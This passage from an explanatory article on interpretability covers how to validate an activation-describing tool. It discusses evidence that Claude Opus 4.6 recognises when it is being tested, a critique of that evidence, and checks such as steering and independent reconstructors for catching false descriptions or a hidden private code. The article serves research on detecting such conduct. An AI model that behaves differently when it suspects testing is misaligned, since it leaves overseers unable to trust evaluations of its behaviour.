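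Šekrst and Geld reply that this advice works best for explanations of ordinary behaviour, which researchers can check by inspecting training data or intervening on the model. But researchers want the tool mainly for finding the model's hidden aims and unspoken suspicions, where they often have nothing to check the descriptions against.

Opus 4.6's awareness of being tested is one such case. According to Anthropic, the descriptions showed signs of it on 26% of problems in a well-known coding test, compared with less than 1% of real conversations on Claude.ai. Nobody can observe the model's belief directly, so Anthropic's researchers tried changes that should affect it. The signs generally became rarer when the researchers made test prompts more realistic, and more common when they steered the model towards the idea of being tested.

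Šekrst and Geld accept that something in the model tracks a difference between tests and real use, but argue that the difference could be the artificial style of the prompts. One of Anthropic's own results supports their caution. The researchers found signs of awareness in two of 50 real coding sessions, and both were conversations about designing tests. The tool may therefore sometimes indicate that the model believes it is being tested when the conversation is only about testing.

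These explanations predict different results, so researchers could test them on real conversations about testing and on realistic tests that never mention it. If the signs depend on the topic or style of the prompt, they are poor evidence of suspicion. They are stronger evidence if they still appear in the realistic tests and also predict changes in behaviour.

### Checks that would catch a false claim

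Šekrst and Geld illustrate the problem with a two-part description of an activation: it responds to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough to reconstruct the activation. If so, the second could be false without affecting the score.

Variance explained would not expose the error, and neither would asking people whether the description sounds right. A simulation score, which tests how well a description predicts activations, could also miss it, because the words "sorry" and "unfortunately" already predict when the activation occurs. Other tests from earlier sections would be more useful:

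1. Compare claims about the input with the input itself. This catches invented names and quotations, but not false claims about the model's reasoning.
2. Replace the claim with a false one of similar length, such as "the model is estimating the reader's social class". If the reconstruction is just as good, the score gives no reason to prefer the original.
3. If the reconstruction changes, steer the model with the difference and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. Compare the result with steering in a random direction.
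4. Test new inputs on which the claim and a rival explanation predict different outputs.

Šekrst and Geld recommend using editing and steering in much the same way. To test the claim about bad news, a researcher could suppress the activation while the model writes a rejection to a job applicant. If the activation represents a decision to soften the news, the rejection should become blunter. If it only promotes apologetic words, "unfortunately" might disappear while the rest of the message stays as gentle as before.

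Passing the steering test would be good evidence but not proof, because steering can work through a pathway the model doesn't normally use, as can the swaps in distributed alignment search (DAS).

A separate reconstructor could reveal a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) compares the scores of the reconstructor trained alongside the verbaliser and an independent one. If the independent reconstructor had been trained on true descriptions, it would map "tax law" to an activation about tax law and fail to recover one about dogs. It might still score well when a description names the wrong Korean king, because that name would produce an activation close to the right one.

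Researchers can't run every check on every claim. The tool generates about 500 tokens for each activation, which makes it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens, even before anyone tests the descriptions. Šekrst and Geld suggest checking more thoroughly when a mistake would be more serious. During early exploration, it may be enough to report how often the tool's checkable claims are false. In an audit, they would require a claim about what an activation does to pass an intervention test before anyone records it.
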